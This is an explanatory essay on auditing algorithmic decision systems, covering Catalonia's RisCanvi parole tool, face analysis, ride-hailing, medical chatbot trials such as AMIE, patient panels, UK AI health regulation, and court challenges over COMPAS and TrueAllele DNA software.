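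The data company Dribia Data Research did have official records. Its *Informe Tiresias* (2024) measured how well RisCanvi separates people who reoffend from people who don't. The report's main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. RisCanvi's full assessment scored 0.65 for reoffending in general and 0.68 for violent reoffending.

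These scores are poor for a tool that can affect someone's liberty, but they are better than random. The full assessment gave a high rating to 18.7% of people who reoffended and 6.4% of those who did not, whereas a random tool would have rated both groups high equally often. The short screening test for breaking the terms of a sentence came closest to random, with an AUC of 0.57, and gave a high rating to none of the people who later broke those terms. Dribia's reoffending figures are imprecise because they come from a much smaller dataset than its other results, but they are better evidence about prediction than Eticas' proxy data.

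Dribia also found that RisCanvi's full assessment gave 81% of reoffenders a low or medium rating. It missed so many because officials had set the cut-offs to avoid wrongly labelling people as high risk. That choice favours inmates more than Eticas' criticism suggests, as long as a medium rating doesn't count against them.

The results differ if medium ratings also count as warnings, as they do in official figures from 2014 cited by AlgorithmWatch. In those figures, RisCanvi flagged 77% of inmates who reoffended and cleared 57% of those who did not, but more than four in five of its warnings were wrong. These figures are consistent if about 11% of inmates reoffended. At that rate, out of 1,000 inmates, RisCanvi would correctly flag about 85 of the 110 reoffenders and wrongly flag about 383 of the other 890, so 82% of its warnings would be false.

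Even experienced auditors can get these fractions backwards. In an earlier article, Eticas wrote that 42.7% of prisoners with a medium or high rating for violence did not reoffend. The figure almost exactly matches the 43% of non-reoffenders whom RisCanvi flagged in 2014, so Eticas probably reversed the fraction. If so, the error made the tool look much better than it was. AlgorithmWatch's article makes a similar mistake in explaining the 77%. A community group should have a statistician check its report before the tool's operator does.

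The evidence on discrimination is also mixed. Dribia found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full assessment, but the screening test made more mistakes about foreigners' risk of reoffending. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) cites Dribia's work as evidence of significant differences in false alarms between Spaniards and foreigners. Castillo had earlier told AlgorithmWatch that he did not find RisCanvi inaccurate or biased, and that it was as good or as bad as similar tools elsewhere.

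Dribia recommended that the department publish RisCanvi's code, open its data to researchers and report on accuracy and bias at least every six months. Dribia also tested a modern machine-learning model that improved the AUC by 3% to 30%, depending on the type of risk. Singh and Castillo's paper describes RisCanvi as still in use, often without up-to-date training data. Neither audit seems to have led to a major change by then.

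### Faces and taxis

Eticas audited Azul, a system from the insurer Zurich. Azul scans a customer's face through a webcam, estimates their age, body mass index and whether they smoke, and suggests a price for life insurance. Eticas had noticed that researchers had tested face analysis for bias against women and people of colour, but not against people whose disabilities affect their appearance. Cedown Jerez, an organisation for people with Down syndrome, recruited volunteers to donate data for the test. Eticas' *Invisible No More* (2023) covers Azul and other commercial face-analysis models.

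A tester can check an estimated age against a birth date, so the audit didn't depend on predictions about the future. The estimates were wrong by up to 21 years, enough for a woman of 30 to be judged 9. The guide reports that software judged adult women with Down syndrome to be children. Eticas' *The Impact of Facial Recognition on People with Disabilities* gives "age prediction inaccuracies" of 7.19% for participants with Down syndrome and 4.45% for the others. Readers need to know whether those percentages measure how often the estimates were wrong or how large the average error was. Either way, the figure is about 1.6 times as high for people with Down syndrome.

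This is good evidence that the software works worse for them, but weaker evidence that they pay more. Life insurance usually costs more as people get older, so a customer whose age Azul greatly underestimates might get a lower price, or no offer at all if it classifies her as a child. The auditors would have to compare the quotes as well as the ages to show financial harm.

The ride-hailing audit tested whether services such as Uber and Bolt treat Roma neighbourhoods worse. Their software uses past travel patterns to set prices and match drivers with passengers, so it could disadvantage these areas even without data on who lives there. Official maps often omit informal Roma settlements. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, a Spanish organisation that works with Roma communities, supplied its own data on where these settlements are. Without that data, the auditors would not have known where to request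 rides.

According to the guide, a service was unavailable 27% of the time in Roma neighbourhoods. To interpret that figure, auditors need to compare it with rates elsewhere in the city. Suppose the service was unavailable 10% of the time across the rest of the city but 25% of the time in other outlying districts. Most of the gap would then come from distance and a shortage of drivers, which would also affect people in those other districts. If the rate there was also 10%, discrimination would be a much more plausible explanation. The auditors would also need to make requests at the same times in the areas they compare, because taxis can be scarce across a whole city on a rainy Friday night.

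### What an outside audit can prove

A single well-documented case can prove that a system is capable of a mistake, but it can't show how often the mistake happens. The way auditors find cases often makes this harder to estimate. For example, Eticas could not get the database behind VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate whether a violent partner will attack again. Instead, it found a public record of homicide victims and worked with the Ana Bella Foundation to reach women who had survived abuse. Records of women who were killed can show that VioGén rated some of them as low risk, but nobody can calculate the rating's accuracy from these records without knowing how many other women with a low rating were never attacked again.

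Sometimes even the operator doesn't know the true outcome. Singh and Castillo explain that a person who returns to prison in Catalonia may be serving a sentence for a crime committed before the first term, so the return doesn't prove reoffending. They had to write a program to apply the complicated legal rules and check its labels with specialists. In their data on 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 39% of people reoffended, while Dribia gives a rate of about 5% for the outcomes it studied. The two rates cover different events and periods, but an outsider with only a published percentage could easily confuse them. Some outcomes also can't be observed, because if an inmate with a high rating stays in prison, nobody finds out what would have happened after release.

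Small samples limit what an audit can prove about how often a problem occurs, but they matter less in a paired test, where the two cases in each pair differ in only one detail. If a chatbot rates a 75-year-old's chest pain as less urgent than a 35-year-old's in 18 of 20 otherwise identical pairs, and does the reverse in the other two, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The result still applies only to the symptoms in the script.

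A system can also change during the audit. If testers enter all the younger patients on Monday and all the older ones on Tuesday, an update on Monday night could look like age discrimination. They can avoid this by mixing the two in random order and recording the time of every query. Eticas' audit of RisCanvi had the same problem over a longer period, since its data came from 2015 and Andrés Pueyo says the tool began distinguishing between more kinds of reoffending in 2016.

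What people see on a platform also depends on what others upload. According to Computer Weekly, Eticas audited YouTube and accused its algorithm of reinforcing stereotypes. The audit found that the algorithm usually showed migrants as large groups of non-white people with hidden faces, and refugees as small groups of white people with visible faces. But news channels may film the two groups that way. To separate the algorithm's influence from theirs, an auditor would have to compare the recommended videos with all the videos YouTube could have recommended.

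### Bans, legal threats and safe harbours

Many companies' terms of service forbid fake accounts, automated queries or attempts to bypass safeguards, which rules out some of the most useful audit methods. Eticas tells auditors to check the terms and local law before they start, but this doesn't help if the terms forbid the only test that would work.

In 2023, Reid Southen, a film artist, tested whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned his account, then a second one he opened to continue. In 2021, AlgorithmWatch ended a project in which about 1,500 volunteers donated data from their Instagram feeds, after Facebook said the project broke its terms. Facebook denied threatening a lawsuit, but AlgorithmWatch feared one, and a small organisation that can't afford to defend itself may have to stop its work even if it could win in court.

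Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Developers would promise not to sue them, which the paper calls a legal safe harbour, and not to suspend their accounts for the research, which it calls a technical one. Independent reviewers could help decide who qualifies for the technical safe harbour. Researchers need both protections because they can't finish a test without an account, even if they are safe from lawsuits.

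Longpre and a larger group extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes at each developer to receive the reports, and a shared centre to pass them to everyone affected. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models. At present, the person who finds it may have to contact each company separately, and may not know which businesses have built products on the models.

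Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. After seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Anthropic and Meta also protected some security research then, but kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Anthropic and OpenAI have since paid outsiders who found ways around their safeguards against biological weapons. Payments like these cover a narrow set of flaws, so a patient who notices that a chatbot plays down chest pain in older people would not qualify.

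A safe harbour would have protected Southen, but it would have done little for the inmates in Catalonia, who had no accounts to ban. The justice department held the data they needed, and only a right to obtain data would remove that obstacle.

### Which audits produce accountability

Even a sound audit may change nothing. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with audits by journalists, campaigners, lawyers, regulators and consultants. They found that only some audits led to accountability, such as a fine, a new rule or the withdrawal of a system. Academic audits usually measured a problem and stopped there. The word "accountability" appeared in just 14% of the abstracts of papers that audited a product, model or algorithm.

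Journalists had the clearest effects. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement that made Facebook stop using an advertising tool for housing. They also helped end the use of a liver allocation algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities. Campaigners and lawyers also got results, often through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union won an order against welfare cuts that an algorithm had calculated for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, helped stop the Home Office from using an algorithm to sort visa applications.

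Birhane and colleagues think auditors' relationships with affected people and with those in power mattered more to their success than their statistical methods. Successful auditors also tended to name a particular system and demand a particular change, and they worked to find harms, publicise results and organise people. Whether an auditor worked inside or outside the company, or before or after release, mattered less. Insiders may struggle to persuade managers, and companies can ignore outsiders or retaliate against them.

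The comparison somewhat overstates the success of journalists and campaigners. Birhane and colleagues searched academic conferences systematically but chose prominent organisations from the other fields, so they probably missed many investigations that led nowhere. Academic work can also take years to have an effect. Gender Shades, a 2018 study of bias in commercial face analysis, eventually led companies to improve their products. The review is therefore better evidence of how audits succeed than of how often each profession's audits succeed.

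An audit can also help the audited organisation avoid pressure. The hiring company HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set its scope. HireVue stopped using facial analysis only after a privacy group complained to the American trade regulator. Critics said HireVue had misrepresented the audit's findings. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) calls using audits to create a false impression of accountability "audit-washing", and recommends that auditors state at the start why they are assessing a system and what they want to achieve.

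Birhane and colleagues could not identify a clear effect from Eticas' work, though their review came out before the RisCanvi audit. On the website for Eticas' *Community-led AI Audits*, a partner credits one of its audits with helping to change VioGén, which is encouraging but not independent evidence. Eticas now advises communities to plan how they will use the findings, such as in a lawsuit or campaign, before they choose a method. In the case of RisCanvi, a lawyer challenging one inmate's parole rating would need that person's scores and the reasons for them, while a campaign to replace the system would need error rates for everyone it rates.

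## Patients and the assessment of medical AI

Medicine has more formal checks on new technology than prisons or ride-hailing companies do. A developer tests its tool, a regulator may have to authorise it, and a hospital decides whether to buy it. Patients can take part at each stage, but usually only to be studied or consulted.

### Who checks a medical AI tool

| Who assesses it | What they decide | How patients can take part |
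|---|---|---|
| Developer and research partners | Whether the tool works well enough to offer | Volunteer for trials, rate the tool, help design the study |
| Research ethics committee | Whether a trial treats its volunteers acceptably | Sit as lay members |
| Regulator | Whether a company may sell the tool as a medical device | Answer consultations |
| Hospital | Whether to buy it, and on which setting | Join a review panel |
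| Clinician | Whether to follow its advice in one case | Ask about it, or object |
| Regulator and safety investigators, after introduction | Whether to issue a warning or withdraw it | Report incidents |

A tool may not go through all of these checks. In Britain, many companies declare their own AI products to be Class I, the lowest-risk class of medical device, which leaves the risks to patients poorly understood, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The British device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), doesn't count some software as a device, including products that only transcribe or summarise consultations for a clinician to check. About 40% of British family doctors reportedly use AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write the notes (Eastern Eye's *Can rules built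 for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*).

Eastern Eye also cites a University of Edinburgh study, which found that patients might say less about matters such as drug use if they knew AI was processing the consultation. A test of the scribe's accuracy would miss this problem, because the notes could be a perfect record of a conversation in which the patient held something back.

Patients can have three roles in an assessment. They can be test subjects, who use the tool while researchers measure what happens, raters, who say how good it was, or decision-makers, who help decide whether anyone uses it. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* similarly distinguishes patients who inform a tool's design from patients who oversee its use, and finds that most guidance covers only design. It argues that oversight needs a body inside the organisation with a duty to receive patients' views and act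 on them.

### What happens when people use the chatbot

The best evidence that test subjects change a result comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios to deal with as if they were at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

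The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Most people completed two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

When the chatbots received the full written scenario, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than people without a chatbot. The chatbots alone chose the right response 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the group without a chatbot.

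The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between people and chatbots. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the information the chatbot needed. Participants included a relevant condition in their final answers only about half as often as the chatbots had mentioned one. A chatbot typically suggested about two conditions, of which about a third were correct, and people were poor at identifying the correct ones. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

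A written test can't detect these failures, because whoever writes the case has already decided which facts matter and put them in. The 1,000 cases behind the hypothetical hospital chatbot's score of 93% had this flaw. Scores on medical exam questions were also a poor guide to how well people did when using a model. In several instances, a model scored over 80% on questions about the relevant conditions while people using it scored below 20% on the scenario.

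However, the participants were acting out scenarios, for which they were paid £2.25 each. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a scenario can convey, but may be too frightened to type clearly. The models date from 2024 and are now far behind the best available. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether the people using them would do better too.

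A 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's tool for medical questions, doesn't settle this because it involved no human users. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave the tool 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, and compared its advice with urgency levels chosen by three doctors, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports serious concerns about the tool's safeguards for people in a suicidal crisis. OpenAI objected that people use the tool in conversations with follow-up questions, not single prompts (Medical Economics). The objection is fair, but it also supports testing with real people, since follow-up questions help only if people answer them well and understand the advice. Repeating the randomised study with current models would show how much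 of the gap remains.

### Google's AMIE and its 98 patients

AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, interviews the patient, keeps a list of possible diagnoses and chooses its next question to narrow them down. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. A hundred patients with urgent appointments exchanged typed messages with AMIE up to five days beforehand, and the analysis included the 98 who kept their appointments.

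AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one, or something very close, in 88 of the 98 cases (90%), and its first choice was right in 55. The 90% is much higher than the 66% to 73% in the British study, probably in part because AMIE asked questions, but the illnesses and the scoring also differed. The AMIE study's outcomes did not include whether patients themselves could pick out the right diagnosis or judge how urgent it was, so it has no equivalent of the British study's most worrying figure. This omission mattered less because the patients were about to see a doctor.

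Doctors judged AMIE's safety, and one watched each conversation live. The doctor had to stop the conversation if the patient seemed in danger or very distressed, if the chat could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. No doctor had to stop any of the 100 conversations, but the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. Doctors also stepped in three times without stopping the chat, once to rule out a possible emergency. Separately, a panel of doctors compared AMIE's treatment plans with those of the clinic's own staff without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in safety but rated the clinic's plans as more practical and cost-effective.

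Patients rated the conversation, including how well AMIE had dealt with their concerns, on questionnaires used to assess doctors. They also answered questions about their attitudes to AI, which became more favourable after the chat. Patients reported high satisfaction, but they answered after the supervising doctor had talked to them and corrected any errors, so some of that satisfaction may be with the doctor. A better attitude to AI isn't evidence of safety either. In the British study, one participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

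Patients could also have judged whether AMIE's plans were practical, which depends partly on whether someone can afford a test or get time off work for it, but they never saw the plans. *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement* recommends that patients help develop the measures for trials of health chatbots, which might have led to questions about affordability and time off work.

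The choice of patients also limits what a hospital can learn from the result. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, so a hospital that wanted a chatbot for its emergency department would learn very little from the study about missed emergencies. The study excluded people whose main language wasn't English, people who had only a phone to type on, and people with mental health complaints or known pregnancies. More than half of the clinic's urgent visits during the study were by people over 60, but only 39% of the participants said they were 50 or older. The screening and exclusions were mostly sensible precautions for a first trial, and Brodeur and colleagues present the study only as evidence of feasibility.

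### Simulated patients

Recruiting 100 patients took about seven months, and developers release new models faster than that. A language model that plays the patient can hold hundreds of conversations in an afternoon without risk to anyone. AMIE's developers used simulated patients to refine the system before real patients tried it.

Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated users predict what real people do. They reran their experiment with a language model in place of each participant, in 300 conversations. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their responses also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right response or none did.

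The simulation barely showed which scenarios real users would find hardest. A simulation that did so could be useful even if its scores were always too high. When simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real users scored only 2 to 3 points higher at choosing what to do. At identifying conditions, simulated and real users' scores were unrelated. This is probably because a language model tends to pass on everything in its instructions, while a person forgets a symptom or mentions only the one that hurts.

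This was one way of simulating patients, using models that are now old, and a simulator trained on real transcripts might do better. Developers can check by having real and simulated patients work through the same cases. They can then rely on the simulation only for the kinds of case where it predicted real patients' results. Even a poor simulation can expose a fault: a chatbot that tells a simulated patient with a heart attack to rest needs fixing, whether or not real patients talk that way. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that a chatbot is safe, because real patients may talk differently.

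Simulated patients are least useful as decision-makers. A hospital could ask 1,000 of them whether catching one more emergency justifies 23 false alarms, but the answer would depend on the model's training and the wording of the prompt. Simulated patients also won't wait in the queue, and they can't object later if the hospital ignores them.

### The patient panel at Stanford

At Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, every proposed use of an AI tool must go through a formal review. A university laboratory called HEAL-AI, co-directed by the law professor Michelle Mello and the anaesthetist Danton Char, conducts the ethics part. The laboratory aims to finish within 30 days and interviews 8 to 10 people about each tool, including patients, the tool's developers and the staff who would use it (HEAL-AI's *Our Process*).

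HEAL-AI also has a standing panel of patients, which started with 10 volunteers in autumn 2024 (HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel*). Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) reports that 14 were recruited. HEAL-AI trains the members in the basics of AI and pays them for their time. For each review, four members read a plain-English description of the tool, including what is known about its performance, and discuss it on a video call. All members can then suggest changes to the draft report.

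Patients discuss, among other subjects, how a predictive tool should divide its errors between false alarms and missed cases, so they can give their preference before the hospital chooses a setting. But the hospital's Data Science Executive Committee, which receives the report and its recommendations, makes the decision, so the process is a well-run consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

The news outlet STAT reported that patients were reshaping decisions on matters such as alert fatigue (staff ignoring warnings because they see so many), missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws, according to Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford's Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*. A patient panel can, for example, describe what it is like to be woken at 4 a.m. for a blood draw, which a hospital's records don't capture. Mello told STAT that clinicians and managers easily "fall in love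 with technological solutions".

Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, conclude that involving patients is feasible and valuable, and say it hasn't slowed the reviews. Two of the four authors are patients on the panel and the other two run the laboratory, so they are describing their own work. HEAL-AI says its assessments sometimes help the hospital refuse a tool. A published list of the panel's objections, with the committee's decision on each, would let outsiders see how often patients changed the outcome.

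The panel came from an existing programme for patient volunteers, and some members have had long careers in computer science. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* warns that recruiting from such circles favours patients who are comfortable with technology and familiar with the health system. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Mayo Clinic, another large American hospital system, has a board of patients and community members that wrote its own framework for judging AI projects. Researchers and managers can choose to bring their projects to that board, whereas Stanford requires a review of every proposed use, so teams there can't skip the ethics assessment to avoid awkward questions.

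Patients can also take part in an assessment before a tool exists. In 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute designed an impact assessment for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a proposed collection of scans from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). A team that wanted to use the scans to build an AI system would first write down who might benefit and who might be harmed. It would then discuss the project at a workshop with patients and other members of the public, and a committee would consider the completed assessment when deciding whether to grant access. The patients would still only advise, but they would do so while the developer needed the NHS's scans and could most easily change its plans.

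### What patients asked for in Britain

Patients and their organisations can also try to change the rules for all hospitals. In Britain, 115 health organisations signed an open letter on AI health information. Nobody has to answer an open letter, though, whereas an official consultation usually leads to at least a reply.

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on new rules. Over the following year, the Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, including patients, clinicians and companies, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Its formal call for evidence drew 761 responses. In each group of respondents, 77% to 88% thought liability law was insufficient or had significant gaps (Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*). The Health Foundation, a charity, and the polling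 company Ipsos also held workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, where accuracy was the top priority for the 78 members of the public who took part.

The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. They respond to most of what patients and the public had asked for, though some do so more firmly than others:

| What people asked for | What the Commission recommended | What its value will depend on |
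|---|---|---|
| To know when AI is used in their care | A "proportionate" approach to telling them, and safety information on each device that anyone can search | Which uses count as too minor to mention |
| Human oversight | New models start under close supervision, like learner drivers | How much supervision continues after full authorisation |
| Strong safety standards | Continuous monitoring, better incident reporting, and fines for manufacturers that break the rules | Whether hospitals have the staff and systems to monitor |
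| Clear accountability when something goes wrong | Contracts that divide duties between manufacturer and hospital, and joint work on redress for patients | Whether an injured patient can get compensation without first working out who was at fault |
| No worse care for any group | Treating health equity as a critical part of safety and performance | Whether anyone publishes results for each group |

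The recommendation on redress looks the weakest. The Commission wants the health department to bring organisations together so that patients have access to redress if their care falls below a reasonable standard. Patients' rights will depend on what comes of that work. The contracts could help the woman in the invented case, because a written division of duties would make it harder for the developer and the hospital to blame each other. But she would not be a party to the contract, and might have to sue before she could read it.

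A demand's adoption also doesn't prove that the people who made it influenced the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. techUK, the British technology industry's association, reported in *Safe, Fast and Trusted* that six of the Commission's ten main findings matched positions it had already put forward. Patients and companies both wanted clearer responsibilities, for instance, so it is hard to say who persuaded the Commission. According to its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026), the Commission's aims also include supporting the government's ambition to make the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world. The public could therefore influence the conditions for using AI much more easily than the decision to use it widely.

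The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026)). This did not immediately change any laws. The MHRA has set ten priorities for the next year, including fair outcomes for underserved groups and stronger checks on products already in use (Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026)).

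Incident reports could give patients more regular influence than a consultation every few years. In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), Rosie Benneyworth, the head of England's health safety investigators, says that patients must have easy ways to raise concerns so that they can influence how AI is governed. Britain already has the Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of problems with medicines and medical devices. But many clinicians don't know that it covers AI devices, and patients probably know even less. Patients also can't report a problem with AI unless they know that AI was involved. If nobody told the woman who waited five hours that a chatbot had put her in the queue, she might blame a busy night or a careless nurse, and her case would never be counted against the chatbot.

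## Defendants, families and students: challenging a system that has judged them

Defendants can't pick a different court, parents can't decline a child abuse investigation, and students have little say in how their exams are marked, whereas patients can sometimes go to another hospital or ignore a chatbot's advice. Defendants, parents and students don't choose the systems that public institutions use to judge them, and they often learn how a system was tested only by contesting their own case. When they contest it, a judge can order people to hand over evidence, which is an advantage over joining a patient panel or running an outside audit.

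### From notice to ruling

A challenge usually goes through five steps, and it can fail at any of them:

| Step | What the person needs | What can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To know that the institution used a system, and what result it gave | Staff keep the score to themselves |
| Request for evidence | The data about them, the test results and perhaps the program's code | The developer claims a trade secret |
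| Expert examination | Someone who can find a fault and explain it to a judge | Money, time and limits on what the expert may see |
| Ruling | A decision-maker who can exclude the result or reverse the decision | The institution had other reasons for its decision |
| Effect on others | A published ruling that other courts or agencies follow | A settlement, a secrecy order or a ruling that binds nobody |

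Most of the prisoners rated by Catalonia's parole tool knew so little about it that they could hardly have begun to challenge it. In the United States, the defendant Eric Loomis took his challenge to a different tool as far as his state's highest court.

### Loomis and the secret formula

Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he was also the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a program that compares a defendant's criminal record and interview answers with data on similar people. It scores the risks of reoffending, violent reoffending and trouble before trial from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

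The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not know how COMPAS had compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret.

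In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers attached to his scores, such as how many times the police had arrested him, and could argue that the scores were wrong. But he could not check the formula, so even if he had proved that the police had arrested him 11 times and not 12, he could not have shown whether the correction should lower his score.

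The justices allowed judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision, and setting the conditions of that supervision. Judges could not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it could not be the deciding factor on supervision. These rules are hard to apply together because choosing between prison and probation is a single decision, and if a low score favors probation, a high score will tend to favor prison.

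Background reports with COMPAS scores must also now include written warnings to the judge that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies raise questions about racial bias, that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that its developer did not design it for sentencing. The warnings are accurate, but a judge can't tell from them how much to discount a score of eight.

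The justices also had difficulty finding out how COMPAS worked. Loomis and the state disagreed about how it used a defendant's sex, because neither side could see the formula. The court approved the use of COMPAS without settling how it worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court had repeatedly asked both sides to explain COMPAS and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but her colleagues had refused it.

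Loomis lost mainly because the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. That reasoning makes it very hard for any defendant to win, because judges must give other reasons for a sentence, and those reasons then show that the score did not decide it. SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records Loomis's petition to the US Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in 2017.

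### Two definitions of a fair score

The Wisconsin court's warning about race drew on an analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* identifies it as ProPublica's work. ProPublica treated a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction that someone would reoffend, then checked whether prosecutors charged that person with a new crime within two years. Its published data give these rates:

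| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who did not reoffend but had a medium or high score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of people who reoffended but had a low score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica considered a score fair if people who don't reoffend are equally likely to get a wrong warning, whatever their race. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS gave Black defendants that warning almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe compared people with the same score and considered the score fair if a warning was about equally likely to be right for each group, a standard COMPAS came close to meeting.

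Both sides could be right about the numbers because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended by this measure, compared with 39% of the white defendants. Suppose a tool flags 70% of reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. If 500 people in one group reoffend, the tool correctly flags 350 of them and wrongly flags 233 of the other 500, or 47%. If 400 people in the other group reoffend, it correctly flags 280 of them and wrongly flags 187 of the other 600, or 31%. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that this conflict is unavoidable when groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect.

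A developer could reduce the gap in wrong warnings by using a higher cut-off for Black defendants. Warnings about them would then be correct noticeably more often than warnings about white defendants, and using different cut-offs by race would also raise legal problems.

The choice between Northpointe's measure and ProPublica's depends on whose question matters most. A judge looking at a high score wants to know how often high scores are right, which Northpointe measures. A defendant who would never reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway, which ProPublica measures. Northpointe's measure also depends more on the quality of the data than it seems to. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, some of the warnings counted as correct predicted only how people would be policed. ProPublica's figures have the same problem, and better access to the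 formula would not fix it.

### Opening the code in New Jersey

Prosecutors in New Jersey charged Corey Pickett with murder after two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City in April 2017. Police found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he fled. The DNA on the revolver was unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program, TrueAllele, linked the DNA to Pickett.

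Programs like TrueAllele are designed to interpret samples that mix several people's DNA, where some fragments may be missing and others may come from contamination. They model the ways the mixture could have arisen and calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data would be if the suspect had contributed with how probable they would be if an unrelated person had. A ratio of 1,000 means the data would be 1,000 times more probable if the suspect had contributed, not that the odds of guilt are 1,000 to one.

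Mark Perlin, Cybergenetics' co-founder, testified for two days at a hearing on whether scientists generally accept the method. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code and the records of its design, testing and bugs, but the trial judge refused their request.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision. It ruled that a defendant who shows a "particularized need" can have an expert examine the code and records of novel DNA software under an order that protects the company's secrets. Trial judges must consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from experts; how specific it is; how to protect the company; and anything particular to the case. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, which had filed a brief for Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology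 and fairness, welcomed the ruling in *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021).

The appeal judges cited earlier reviews that had found serious problems. A review of a breathalyser's code in New Jersey had found significant errors. New York City's DNA program had been used in thousands of prosecutions before a 2017 review found it unreliable. In 2015, analysts had also found errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. But prosecutors asked the court to reconsider. According to Cybergenetics, they argued that testing, not reading the code, had revealed the problems in the two DNA programs.

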